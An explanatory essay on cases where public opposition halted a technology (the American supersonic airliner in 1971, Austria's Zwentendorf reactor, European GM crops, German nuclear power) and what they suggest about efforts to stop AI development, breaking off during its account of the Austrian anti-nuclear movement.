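# When public opposition stopped a technology, and whether it could stop AI

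## What counts as the public stopping a technology

Most technologies that people object to come into use anyway, but a few never do, and a few others are later abandoned. Four well-known cases are the American supersonic airliner, which Congress stopped funding in 1971; the Austrian nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, which voters kept from opening in 1978; genetically modified (GM) crops, which European shops and governments turned against from 1998; and nuclear power in Germany, which parliament decided in 2011 to phase out and which ended in 2023. People who want to slow or stop the development of artificial intelligence now cite some of these cases as precedents, so it matters what happened in them and how much of it was due to the public.

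Zwentendorf looks like the simplest case of the public stopping a technology. The nuclear plant, 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was complete, and *The AAI-Page* (1998), from the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor, describes it as ready for start-up. On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted in a national referendum against putting it into operation, and the reactor never ran. The result announced that evening was 1,606,308 votes against and 1,576,839 for, according to *The year 1978* on the plant's own website. The margin was 29,469 (about 30,000 in the final count), so the reactor would have had a majority if 14,735 of the people who voted no had voted yes.

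In one sense, the public clearly stopped the reactor, but even this easy case is complicated. Voters had a say only because parliament had sent them the question. *Volksabstimmung*, an entry in the Austria-Forum encyclopedia, explains that an ordinary law goes to a national vote if a majority of the lower house votes to send it there. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had also linked a yes vote to his political future, according to *After the referendum*, another page on the plant's website, and some people may have voted against him rather than the reactor.

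### Halt, reversal, restriction and delay

A **halt** is a binding decision, or a refusal by the market, that keeps a technology from coming into use or from spreading. A **reversal** is the withdrawal of a technology already in wide use. A **restriction** allows a technology but limits where, how or by whom it can be used. A **delay** means the technology arrives late, but in roughly the form its makers intended.

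| Technology | Where | Date | Stage reached | Who made the binding decision | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supersonic airliner | United States | 1971 | Prototypes under construction, none flown | Congress, by refusing further money | Halt |
| Nuclear power | Austria | 1978 | Plant finished, no permit to start it | Voters, in a referendum; parliament then passed a ban | Halt |
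| GM crops | European Union | From 1998 | A few crops approved, little planted | Governments, by blocking approvals; supermarkets, by refusing to stock | Halt (of planting) |
| Nuclear power | Germany | 2011, completed 2023 | Reactors in service for decades | Parliament, by law | Reversal |

The stage a technology has reached when it is stopped determines what its owner can lose. The Zwentendorf nuclear plant was finished, but in VfGH (1983), Austria's Constitutional Court quoted a district court's finding that the owner had not yet obtained the start-up permit when parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978. The owner sought about 7.2 billion schillings in compensation. The district court refused because, without a permit, the owner had no right to run the plant that the ban could take away. A regional court found this reasoning too hasty, since the ban also destroyed a goal the owner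 had openly pursued for years, but the Constitutional Court let the ban stand. The owner of a reactor that had been selling electricity for twenty years would have had a much better argument for compensation.

GM crops are hard to classify. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts them among the technologies on which protest beat commercial interests. A commenter doubted that Europe had a moratorium, because the EU officially imports many GM products and its farmers grow one GM crop. Both can be right, since planting hardly spread, which counts as a halt, while trade in GM products continued under rules, which counts as a restriction. Anyone who says that Europe "stopped" GM crops should therefore specify which activity stopped.

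Halts and delays are hard to tell apart while they are happening. Kreisky accepted the 1978 vote, but he and the next government kept looking for ways to start the plant. According to the Haus der Geschichte Österreich, the Austrian museum of contemporary history, only the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended those efforts. For more than seven years after the vote, the Austrian halt could still have turned into a delay.

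These definitions deliberately leave out what the research group AI Impacts calls "resisted technological temptations", cases in which concerns about ethics or harm to others outweighed someone's incentive to go ahead. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes nuclear power in some countries, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, which ethics boards have held back, and geoengineering, where scientists and environmental groups have blocked experiments. Such restraint can happen with hardly any public involvement.

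### Opinion, opposition and the decision

Public opinion is what a sample of people say in surveys. Organised opposition is the action some people take against a technology, through campaigns, lawsuits, marches and boycotts. The decision is an act by whoever has the power to stop the technology. Writers on these cases often confuse the three, which is seriously misleading because a large majority can dislike a technology for decades without putting any permit at risk.

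In Austria, most of the people who voted against nuclear power were not part of the movement against it. Forum Politische Bildung's *1978* (1998), a collection for civic education, includes an account by the political scientist Herbert Gottweis, who cites estimates of about 500,000 people in the movement at its height. That was a very large number for a small country, but less than a third of those who voted no. Haus der Geschichte Österreich's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* lists the movement's methods as demonstrations, letters to newspapers, public discussions and publications, all aimed at changing opinion. One of the movement's earliest actions was a protest march through Austria by eight people.

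The movement got its referendum because opposition had unsettled the political parties, not because it had asked for one. Gottweis explains that opponents had raised the idea earlier, and that it came back when the governing Social Democrats saw that they would have to answer for the start-up alone, because the conservative People's Party had become vague and the small Freedom Party was critical. A survey would not have shown how opposition changed the parties' calculations and led to the vote.

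### Three tests of whether opposition caused a halt

One test is timing. If opinion shifted or protest began only after a decision, it did not cause the decision. Opposition that came first is only weak evidence of a cause, because an accident can alarm the public and the minister in the same week. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power constantly cite disasters such as Fukushima, but says it doesn't know how much the disasters shaped opinion and how much they just gave existing opponents a memorable example.

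One test is whether the people who made the decision were responding to public opposition. Minutes, budget speeches and changes in a party's position can show this, but private papers are better evidence, since a politician may credit the public with a decision he wanted anyway. In a referendum the voters themselves decide, so the test is whether whoever called the vote did so in response to the opposition.

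The most important test is whether the decision would probably have gone the other way without the opposition. Nobody can run this test, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as plans drawn up before the protests or the fate of similar projects elsewhere.

Pelinka (1983), in *The nuclear power referendum in Austria*, observed that the campaign turned indirectly into a confrontation between government and opposition, so the reactor might have won without Chancellor Kreisky's threat to resign. PLAGE, an Austrian anti-nuclear group, counters with a survey of 1,500 people from the summer of 1980, when Kreisky was still in office, in which 52.5% remained against the plant. This is a fair reply, though from an interested party, but it isn't decisive. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so opinion could have been almost evenly split, and by 1980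 people had also heard of the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The survey makes it less likely that the threat alone explains the no vote, but it doesn't show how people would have voted in 1978 without it.

Commercial failure causes the most trouble when judging whether a technology would have gone ahead without public opposition. Suppose a company wants to build cargo airships. It needs 60 orders to cover its costs, and after five years it has 11. Its bank has said it will not renew a loan due on 30 June. In March, people who live near the planned airfield start protesting. By May, 70% of the town opposes the project, according to a poll. On 10 June, the council refuses the permit and gives the protests as its reason. The campaigners celebrate, and the company blames the council, which is less embarrassing than admitting it had too few orders.

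The timing fits, and the council plainly responded to the protests. But even with the permit, the company would have run out of money twenty days later. The protests changed only when the venture ended and how its end was reported. A historian who had read the newspapers but not the bank's letter would count this as a victory for public opposition.

If earlier protests had held up the test flights for three years, and customers had cancelled because they were tired of waiting, the empty order book would be partly the protesters' work, and "it was failing anyway" would no longer be a rival explanation. An AI Impacts post gives a similar account of American nuclear power, in which public outcry led to safety rules, the rules raised the cost of building a plant tenfold, and companies built fewer plants and so learned less about building them cheaply. The post says that it sounds more confident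 than its author is, and the tenfold figure deserves particular caution. But the mechanism is plausible, so we have to ask when a project began to fail as well as whether it was failing.

AI Impacts raises another doubt about its own cases that also applies here. A technology can be worth a great deal to society even if no single firm could collect much of that value. If nobody had a strong incentive to develop the technology, the opposition had less to overcome than its value to society suggests.

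### Six conditions, for now only hypotheses

Comparing the cases suggests six conditions under which opposition might succeed:

1. **Decision point:** a dated, binding decision, such as a vote, a budget or a permit, can end the project.
2. **Salient opposition:** people act on their objection when they vote or buy, and do not merely state it when asked.
3. **Divided elites:** major parties, ministries, experts or firms disagree openly about the technology.
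4. **Substitute:** people can get what the technology provides in another way, at a cost they will accept.
5. **Low entrenchment:** few users, jobs and investments yet depend on the technology.
6. **Weak rivalry:** a country that stops alone loses little to countries that go on.

Each condition has a plausible rationale, but that is not evidence that it matters. On low entrenchment, *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the most visible downsides of restraint grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on the technology. It acknowledges that job losses or misuse could instead push opinion toward restraint. Germany also fits this condition poorly, since its reactors had been running for decades. On weak rivalry, *Go Mobilize*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on the lessons of the GM protests,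 points out that GM crops had limited geopolitical significance, whereas people increasingly describe AI as a race between the United States and China.

A disaster is not on the list. It may well help, but *Go Mobilize* also notes that GM crops had no clear event demonstrating large-scale harm, and Europe still turned against them.

### Why four successes are not enough

All four cases are included because the technology stopped, which is a bad way to find out why technologies stop. Geddes (1990) explained the problem to political scientists in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*. Someone who studies only cases with the outcome of interest can learn what those cases share, but not whether cases without that outcome share it too.

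Geddes tested a claim that scholars had drawn from five fast-growing economies (Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico). All five governments kept organised labour weak, and the scholars concluded that weak labour helps growth. Geddes scored countries from 1 to 4 on how far they repressed labour and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. The scores accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries, but only 7% across a much wider set of developing countries that included slow growers. In the wider set, more repression went with very slightly slower growth, and plenty of countries had repressed their unions and stayed poor. Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory, since a test with a single variable can't do that.

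The same could happen to any of the six conditions. For example, all four technologies in the table faced a body that could reject them, but so does almost every power station that gets built.

In February 1979, three months after the Austrian vote, Switzerland had its own decision point when it voted on an initiative against nuclear power. Opposition was salient enough to bring out 920,480 votes. Elites were divided. Swissvotes, a database of Swiss referendums, records that the Social Democrats and environmental organisations supported the initiative, most of the centre and right opposed it, and the two big trade union federations made no recommendation. The initiative lost by 48.8% to 51.2%, and by 9 to 14 in the count of cantons, which it also needed to win. Someone who had studied only Austria might have attributed its result to those three conditions, but Switzerland had the same conditions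 and the opposite result. The margin was small enough to attribute the results in both countries partly to luck.

Choosing which failures to compare takes judgement. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls*, found that disputes about selection bias often get stuck on how to define the outcome and what to compare it with. It is sensible to compare the four cases with technologies that also drew organised opposition, preferably the same technology in a similar country, because we can learn little about when opposition works from technologies that nobody minded.

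Even good comparisons can show only so much with so few cases. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and three halts, one reversal and a handful of failures leave most of those combinations without an example. The cases can show that a condition is not necessary, if a halt or reversal happened without it, or not sufficient, if opposition failed despite it. They can't show how much a condition contributes alongside the other five.

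## How Congress ended the American supersonic airliner in 1971

Between 1963 and 1971 the United States government spent nearly a billion dollars developing the supersonic transport, or SST, a passenger plane that would fly at almost three times the speed of sound. Boeing was working on two prototypes when Congress cut off the money, and neither flew. The SST met the first of the six conditions, a decision point, many times over because Congress had to vote money for it almost every year.

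### A project that needed new money every year

The SST was vulnerable because it depended on public money and would end unless legislators renewed its funds. Opponents of such a project only have to stop the next payment. Companies pay for most AI development themselves, so its opponents have to persuade some authority to forbid it.

Banning the SST by law would have been much harder than ending its funding. A ban would have needed the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto, and every president from Kennedy to Nixon wanted the plane. The majorities that ended its funding in March 1971 were 51% in the House of Representatives and 53% in the Senate. In 1963, Congressman Roman Pucinski, whose district lay beside Chicago's main airport, introduced a bill that would in effect have outlawed supersonic flight over the United States. It died in committee, according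 to *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974).

The government paid for the SST because no aircraft company could afford to risk so much (American Heritage, 2000) and because officials feared losing the market to Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. Kennedy announced the programme on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan American World Airways ordered six Concordes. He wanted the manufacturers to pay 25% of the development costs, but they were unhappy about risking a quarter of a billion dollars. Two financial advisers, Eugene Black and Stanley Osborne, recommended that the government pay 90%, and the Johnson administration agreed.

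The companies had reason to be reluctant about the supersonic transport (SST). *The Supersonic Transport*, a case study by Primack and von Hippel, notes that Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, even though the institute had found "no economic justification for an SST program". Kennedy told Congress that the project might have to stop if the engineering problems proved too hard, if the plane could not cover its costs, or if its noise disturbed the public too much.

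### Booms over Oklahoma City

The noise Kennedy meant was the sonic boom. A plane pushes on the air in front of it, sending out pressure waves at the speed of sound. A plane flying slower than sound stays behind these waves, so the air ahead has time to move aside. A plane flying faster than sound outruns them, and they pile up into a shock wave that trails behind it in a cone. When the cone passes over people on the ground, the air pressure jumps and they hear a bang.

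The cone follows the plane for as long as it flies supersonically, so everyone in a strip tens of miles wide along the route hears a boom, not only people near the point where the plane "breaks the sound barrier". A heavier plane makes a stronger boom. Engineers measure a boom's strength by the jump in pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal set a limit of 1.5 for an SST at cruising speed and compared 2.5 to thunder or an explosion at close range.

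In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency in charge of the SST, tested how much noise from sonic booms people would put up with. For five months, military jets flew over Oklahoma City at supersonic speed about eight times a day, on a fixed schedule. The booms averaged 1.3 pounds per square foot. Bell counts 1,254 flights, 15,452 complaints and 4,901 claims for damage such as broken glass and cracked plaster. At the end, 73% of the residents polled thought they could learn to tolerate booms of that strength.

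The FAA remained optimistic. The director of the SST project said in 1968 that people would come to accept the boom, as they had accepted the unpleasant side effects of other advances in transport. Most respondents did think they could get used to the booms, but Oklahoma City had about 300,000 people, so if the respondents were typical, some 80,000 residents either could not imagine getting used to them or weren't sure. The question also favored the plane, since people can learn to tolerate much that they would never choose.

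The actual SST would have produced stronger booms than the test flights did. In 1966 an unnamed official told the New York Times, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." Boeing had won the contract with a "swing-wing" design, in which the wings pivoted in flight to suit different speeds, but gave it up in 1968 because the mechanism was too heavy. The FAA then accepted a much larger plane. Its weight rose to 750,000 pounds, more than twice Kennedy's target, and its expected boom at cruising speed rose to 2 pounds per square foot, about 50% stronger than the average in Oklahoma City.

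### From one Swedish expert to a lobby in Washington

Suisman writes in *The Great Boomdoggle* that the opposition centred on Bo Lundberg until about 1966. Lundberg headed Sweden's aeronautical research institute, had campaigned against supersonic airliners since 1960, and worked out many of the technical arguments that later opponents used. He had little effect on Congress, which approved the programme's $140 million without opposition in 1965, the year he published an article against the SST in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

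But that article reached William Shurcliff, a physicist who helped run a particle accelerator in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In March 1967 he and the Harvard biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom. Shurcliff ran it from home, mostly in the evenings, and addressed newsletters to its roughly 4,000 members with a machine he had built from wood, hinges, rubber bands and a bicycle handlebar grip. He sent press releases to about 200 newspapers, and in 1967 and 1968 an average of five newspapers a day printed something from them. He also drew maps of the "bang zones" where people would hear regular booms. His paperback handbook on the SST sold more than 100,000 copies.

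Primack and von Hippel give Shurcliff more credit than anyone else for keeping SSTs from flying over the United States. But if we judge the League by votes in Congress, it had achieved nothing by the end of 1969. A Senate amendment to cut the SST's money got 31 votes in 1966, before the League existed. Similar amendments got 19 votes in 1967 and 22 in December 1969. (The 1966 amendment would have left the programme $80 million, so it was easier to support.)

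The Coalition Against the SST, a lobbying organisation, was founded in 1970. Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked in the Department of Transportation, brought the opposing groups together with money from a wealthy schoolteacher, and Shurcliff's League later provided a large part of the funds. The campaign had begun with noise but was now at least as much about money, and the Coalition was good at arguments that politicians could use with their voters. When the department sent members of Congress maps of the SST subcontracts their states could expect, the economist George Eads drew a map for the Coalition showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes for the plane than they got back. The Coalition also worked with Senate aides to persuade fifteen prominent economists, from Milton Friedman on the right to John Kenneth Galbraith on the left, to publish statements against the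 SST.

### What Nixon's own advisers thought

The campaigners had help from inside the government. Soon after taking office in 1969, President Nixon ordered two reviews of the SST. A committee of senior officials, divided into panels, carried out one of them. The environment panel reported that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. The economics panel seriously doubted that the SST could compete with ordinary jets, and another panel thought that Concorde, the original reason for the hurry, was itself in trouble. The committee's chairman wrote such a favourable summary that Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told him it was unacceptable. The physicist Richard Garwin led the other review, in which a group of outside experts recommended ending the contracts. Nixon still announced in September 1969 that the SST would go ahead.

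Henry Reuss, a congressman from Wisconsin, fought to get the committee's papers released, and they appeared in the Congressional Record on 31 October 1969. The White House refused to release Garwin's report, which came out only after a lawsuit, in August 1971, when Congress had already ended the SST. But DuBridge had mentioned the report in public, so congressional committees invited Garwin to testify, and members heard his opinions without seeing the report. DuBridge changed sides. In 1969 he had written that the government should not subsidise a plane with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance", but he later told a congressman that he was a soldier and would support the president's decision.

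Garwin's most famous claim was that one SST taking off would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. The arithmetic is correct. He put the SST at 125 decibels and the limit for ordinary jets at 108. Every 10 decibels multiplies the energy of a sound by ten, so a difference of 17 multiplies it by 10^1.7, or about 50. But people hear an extra 10 decibels as roughly a doubling of loudness, so the SST would have sounded only about three times as loud. Karl Kryter, who had devised the scale, thought Garwin's example was overkill, but he also thought it unacceptable to triple or quadruple a noise that some people already found intolerable.

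### Ozone and the bill

The most frightening arguments against the SST were about the stratosphere, the high, calm layer of the atmosphere where it would fly. Exhaust can stay there for one to three years. In May 1970 Russell Train, the chairman of Nixon's Council on Environmental Quality, testified that a fleet of 500 supersonic airliners could eventually increase the water there by 50 to 100%. He warned that this could warm the earth's surface and destroy some of the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

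Scientists disagreed about how much supersonic airliners would harm the ozone layer. A summer study organised by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1970 tended to discount the danger, but recommended taking measurements before anyone flew a fleet. In March 1971 the physicist James McDonald told a House committee that the planes could cause 10,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. William Kellogg, an atmospheric scientist who supported the plane, replied that this was one person in 20,000, and that the loss of ozone was about what someone would experience by moving from Washington to Boulder, Colorado. He admitted that the risk was not trivial.

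The chemist Harold Johnston made a much more alarming claim, that 500 SSTs could destroy half the ozone within a year. Bell cites a newspaper report of it from 30 May 1971, after Congress had finished voting. Johnston blamed nitrogen oxides in the exhaust, while much of the earlier testimony concerned water vapour. A few years later, Primack and von Hippel thought water vapour was perhaps less of a problem. When Congress voted in March 1971, therefore, nobody could yet confirm or rule out the possible harm to the ozone.

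Supporters reasonably answered that two prototypes could not hurt the atmosphere and would help settle the question. But they also promised that the government would get its money back once Boeing had sold 300 planes, which made it hard to argue that only two planes were at stake.

William Proxmire, a senator from Wisconsin, had been attacking that bill since 1963, when he argued that if the government paid a manufacturer's whole bill, it would end up running the company's engineering and production. He called this nationalisation. By 1971 many economists supported him. Paul Samuelson, a Nobel laureate, testified that the $800 million already spent was no reason to go on, since the same argument would be even stronger after $1.8 billion. Garwin's panel thought that moving from prototypes to production might cost another $3 to $5 billion. Industry and the unions promised 150,000 jobs in an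 advertisement, but the Harvard economist Wassily Leontief expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future.

### Six votes

Congress took a year to kill the SST, and the House changed its mind twice in that time, though people often say a single vote ended it.

| Date | Chamber | Proposal | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 May 1970 | House | Delete the SST's $290 million | Rejected, 86 to 102 |
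| 3 December 1970 | Senate | Delete the $290 million | Passed, 52 to 41 |
| 18 March 1971 | House | Refuse further money | Passed, 215 to 204 |
| 24 March 1971 | Senate | Restore the money | Rejected, 46 to 51 |
| 12 May 1971 | House | Spend the closing-down money on development instead | Passed, 201 to 195 |
| 19 May 1971 | Senate | Strike out that money | Passed, 58 to 37 |

In 1970 the administration asked Congress for three times as much money as the year before, because Boeing was ready to build the plane. In May the House voted by having tellers count members without recording their names. Supporters then won a vote to end debate, 176 to 162, so no member had to go on record about the plane itself.

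After the Senate voted against the SST in December, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on $210 million. The House accepted the deal, but opponents in the Senate refused to let it come to a vote. The SST's money was part of the budget for the whole Department of Transportation, which was about to run out of funds. Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023) reproduces the law that broke the deadlock. Signed on 2 January 1971, it funded the whole department, including the SST, but only until 30 March. Because the SST depended on public money, the deadlock left it with only three months of funding, whereas a privately financed project would have been free to continue.

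By March 1971 the House had 56 new members and a new rule that allowed it to record each member's vote on an amendment. NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. supersonic project set-back* reports two votes on 18 March. The House first voted against the SST by 218 to 204 (Bell has 217 to 203), then confirmed that decision by 215 to 204, the vote shown in the table.

Nixon lobbied hard for votes in the Senate. According to Time's *How the SST Died*, he wrote to Margaret Chase Smith of Maine, an undecided Republican, that he was pleased to keep open a naval shipyard on her state's border, and she showed the letter to reporters. He had no other plan for saving the SST. In a briefing transcript at the Ford Library, a reporter asks whether the White House had written to bankers about financing the plane privately, and Nixon's press secretary answers that he knows of no such letters. After the Senate vote, a law of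 30 March funded the department through the end of June, except for the SST.

The House voted in May to revive the programme (Voteview, *92nd Congress > House > Vote 51*), which shows how close the contest was. But the SST needed new money from both chambers, as it had in March, so the Senate's refusal a week later ended the revival. There was also less left to restart, because Boeing had laid off more than 5,000 workers, broken up its design team and closed the factory, as Time reported that month.

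### How much of this was the public's doing

Lundberg had been campaigning against the SST for ten years, and Shurcliff for more than three, when the Senate first turned against it. But other things that may have influenced the decision also came before it. Between December 1969 and December 1970, the number of senators voting to cut off the money rose from 22 to 52. During that year, people held the first Earth Day, a nationwide day of environmental teaching and protest, and environmental groups pressed election candidates to take a position on the SST. There was also a request for three times as much money for the project, at a time when the economy was weak and the Vietnam War was straining the budget.

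The timing is some evidence that public pressure helped stop the plane. The doubts of Nixon's committee, about cost as well as noise, became public in October 1969, but both chambers still voted for the SST that winter by large majorities. If a poor business case had been enough to stop the plane, it should have done so then. Over the next year, the cost rose and far more people started paying attention.

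Some members clearly felt the attention. Washington State's two senators, Warren Magnuson and Henry Jackson, represented Boeing's home and chaired committees that controlled billions of dollars, so they could usually trade favours for votes. An aide to Magnuson later said that they had tried everything, but that this doesn't work on an issue the whole country is watching. Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a close friend of Jackson's who had previously voted for the plane, voted against it in March 1971 and said his mail had run heavily against the plane. Time gives no count of the letters, and his friends suspected that his wife's worries about ecology had more to do with his vote. Neither his mail nor the Oklahoma City survey, which covered one city in 1964, shows what most Americans thought of the SST in 1971.

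The best evidence of what moved Congress comes from its members. In 1974 Bell sent questionnaires to nearly 400 of them, including every House member who had changed sides. Most respondents who said they had switched from supporting the SST to opposing it cited its cost or better uses for the money. Several still liked the plane and hoped that someone would build it one day. Only a minority mentioned noise or pollution. Yet some members who had switched because of the cost, including former Idaho senator Len Jordan, thought that environmental opposition had been critical to the defeat.

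The members who answered may have been right about themselves and taken their view of their colleagues from the newspapers. Politicians may also prefer to remember making a sober judgement about money rather than changing their minds under pressure. Many members never answered, and those who did were recalling events from three or four years before. Bell concluded that neither the economic nor the environmental opposition could have beaten the SST alone, which seems right.

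The noise and cost explanations overlap, because the noise made the plane a worse investment. Many of the FAA's sales forecasts assumed that the SST would fly supersonically over land. But in 1969 Nixon's administration promised that there would be no sonic booms over the United States, and the FAA proposed a formal ban the following April. A plane that could use its speed only over oceans would have fewer routes, so airlines would need fewer planes. Leo Beranek, an acoustics expert who supported the SST, said that making the engines quiet enough for a real reduction in airport noise would add nearly 50,000 pounds to the plane's weight, and its entire payload was only about 50,000 pounds. The SST also had problems that the protesters did not cause, including the failure of its swing-wing design and fuel consumption per seat about twice that of a Boeing 747.

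Congress would very probably have kept paying for the SST in 1971 if nobody had protested. The plane would have survived in the House on 18 March if six members had voted the other way, and in the Senate on 24 March if three had. With margins that small, almost anything that worked against the plane could have been decisive, and it is hard to believe that several years of organised opposition moved fewer than six votes.

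The SST was also easier to stop because work on it was at an early stage. American Heritage suggests that the arguments for the SST might have won if more money and jobs had depended on it. A Boeing spokesman put the number of SST jobs in Seattle at 4,800 in December 1970, when the company's plants there employed about 55,000 people. Some of Bell's respondents had switched from opposing the SST to supporting it because the government had already spent so much on it. More of them would probably have switched if the vote had come two years later.

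The threat of foreign competition swayed Congress less than the programme's supporters had hoped. Fear of Concorde had started the programme, but Congress ended it while Concorde and a Soviet rival were both flying. Opponents could point out that neither aircraft had yet proved profitable.

It is much less certain whether the protests kept a fleet of American SSTs from flying. Boeing's plane could not have entered service before 1978, and in 1973 Pan American and TWA, two of the airlines most interested in supersonic travel, gave up their options on Concorde because they didn't expect to sell enough tickets. Without the protests, the SST might well have failed a few years later, after costing a good deal more. But a government can keep funding a bad investment for a long time. Mary Goldring, the business editor of the Economist, told Congress in 1970 that Britain would have left the Concorde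 project years earlier if it had looked only at the costs, and that it had stayed because of a treaty, 60,000 jobs and the fear of losing face.

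## How Austria's voters kept a finished reactor shut in 1978

Austrians stopped the nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in one day, with a referendum on a single question. The government had called the vote expecting to win, but it was bound by the result. None of the other cases has such a clear decision point. Congress, for example, needed six votes and most of a year to end the SST.

### Binding votes, advisory votes and elections

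Austrian law has three ways to consult voters directly, and only one has a binding result, as Martinovsky (2012) explains in *Repräsentative Demokratie in Österreich am Beispiel der Volksabstimmung über das Kernkraftwerk Zwentendorf*. In a *Volksabstimmung*, voters decide whether a bill that parliament has passed becomes law. A *Volksbefragung* only asks for their opinion, and a *Volksbegehren* is a petition. The 1978 vote was a binding *Volksabstimmung*. According to Stadtamt Pregarten's *Volksabstimmungen* (2020), a town's record of its referendum results, the ballot asked whether parliament's bill on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, meaning the start-up of Zwentendorf, should become law. A majority voted No, so it did not. A Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper Press, *Kreisky may quit over atom poll* (1978), wrongly called the referendum "constitutionally non-binding".

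After an advisory vote, the government still has to decide, and it can cite a low turnout or a confusing question as a reason to go ahead. Sweden's nuclear referendum of 1980 was advisory. In Austria more than a third of the electorate stayed at home and the two sides finished less than one percentage point apart, so a government that wanted to ignore an advisory result would have had plenty of excuses. Two years later Austrians signed rival petitions for and against nuclear power, and Martinovsky writes that neither achieved anything. (Local votes on data centres can be binding too, but they settle the fate of one site.)

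An election is even less suited to deciding a single issue, because each voter has one vote for everything a party stands for. In May 1979, six months after the referendum, the Social Democrats won 51.02% of the vote, the best result in their history, according to Forum Politische Bildung. They had built the reactor and campaigned for it, but by then parliament had banned nuclear power, so people could vote for Chancellor Bruno Kreisky without getting his reactor. We can't tell how they would have voted if the plant had still been at stake, though it is hard to imagine them voting out a popular chancellor over one power station.

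The American SST needed new money from Congress almost every year, but the Austrian government was not obliged to hold a vote on Zwentendorf. Martinovsky writes that in early 1978 the Social Democratic leadership still considered the matter unsuitable for a referendum. The government then chose to call one, and lost it a few months later.

### Agreement in parliament, quiet in the village

In the 1960s the Austrian parliament unanimously passed all the laws needed for nuclear plants, according to *Die "Bürger" versus die "Mächtigen"* (Natter, 1987). A government of the conservative People's Party included a commercial reactor in its energy plan in 1969. In 1971, with the Social Democrats in power, a company owned by the national electricity group and most of the provincial utilities decided to build one at Zwentendorf. The trade unions and employers' associations, which settled much of Austria's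 economic policy between themselves, were in favour too.

The electricity industry had been the most hesitant because, according to Bayer's *Die Ablehnung der Kernenergie in Österreich*, it could still build cheap hydroelectric plants and Austria had no uranium deposits. The plant's owner nevertheless told viewers in a television advertisement, quoted by Haus der Geschichte Österreich, that "we have Uranium here". Nuclear Heritage's *Anti-nuclear Movement in Austria* puts the plant's expected share of Austrian electricity at about 10%, which was useful but replaceable.

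People near the site mostly liked the project or didn't care. Bayer cites figures for the early 1970s in which more than 50% of the region's population was in favour and more than 30% indifferent, so less than a fifth opposed it. Zwentendorf was a village of commuters hoping for jobs, and the large farmers nearby belonged to a farmers' association close to the People's Party, whose provincial governor had fought to get the plant. Natter reports that about fifty villagers authorised environmentalists from Vienna to submit a question to parliament for them, then withdrew under pressure from local notables. Some of the people recorded as indifferent may therefore have had objections they were wary of voicing.

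The plant needed a permit, but its opponents could not use the permit procedure to stop it either. Under the radiation protection law, affected citizens had no formal standing in the procedure. In 1972 the environmentalist Walther Soyka came to the hearing on the building permit with more than 900 authorisations from other people, and police removed him from the room.

### Marches against a Swiss reactor

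The opposition that eventually reached Zwentendorf began at the other end of Austria, in the westernmost province of Vorarlberg. Switzerland was planning a reactor at Rüthi, a few kilometres from the Vorarlberg town of Feldkirch, and tens of thousands of people marched against it between 1972 and 1975. The organisers were mainly conservatives from the World Union for the Protection of Life, and the province's biggest newspaper, the *Vorarlberger Nachrichten*, supported them. Bayer puts the largest demonstration at about 20,000 people, equal to about one in eight of the province's electorate in 1978.

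By the mid-1970s the Austrian government felt obliged to protest officially to Switzerland about a planned reactor at Rüthi, just across the border, while it was building its own reactor 35 kilometres from Vienna. The rest of Austria took little notice at the time. Switzerland never built the Rüthi plant.

It took more notice of St. Pantaleon, near Linz, where Austria's second reactor was supposed to go. A citizens' initiative there polled residents by post, with a notary supervising. Natter reports that 70% replied and 90% of those were against the plant, so at least 63% of everyone asked opposed it. Students from a Maoist group and conservative nature lovers both campaigned against the plant, but they spent part of their joint events arguing with each other. After people of all kinds occupied the building site of a West German reactor at Wyhl in February 1975, left-wing Austrians who had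 thought nuclear power a side issue began to take it seriously.

In April 1975 Kreisky attended a public discussion in Linz at which most of the audience opposed the St. Pantaleon plant. He spoke cautiously of a difficult decision that would have to be made one day. National television broadcast extracts. That month the authorities postponed construction by a year, and in the summer by at least two more. Natter points out that the delays refuted the electricity industry's published forecasts that the country would need the power sooner.

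### An information campaign for the other side

With an election due in 1975 and the conflicts in West Germany in mind, Kreisky promised a national information campaign about nuclear power. It began in autumn 1976 with panel discussions around the country, in which experts were to argue for and against the technology. The campaign was based on the assumption that people opposed nuclear power because they didn't know enough about it, and that a neutral audience would be reassured by hearing both sides.

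The audience was not neutral. Earlier in 1976, opponents had formed a national network, the Initiative of Austrian Nuclear Power Opponents (IÖAG), partly in response to the announcement of the campaign. It had four demands: no start-up at Zwentendorf, no more reactors in Austria, none near its borders, and no storage of nuclear waste in the country. The list was short enough for Maoists, Catholic youth groups, doctors and farmers to agree on. (The farmers came especially from the Waldviertel, a northern region where the government wanted to store the waste.)

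The government paid for a meeting in each region, and the IÖAG filled the halls with its own people. Bayer describes events attended almost entirely by opponents, who denounced the invited experts as the nuclear lobby in front of reporters from the whole country. Young women with no scientific standing openly challenged the authority of professors. The meetings also gave local opponents a place to meet one another, and on the day of the last discussion they demonstrated in several cities.

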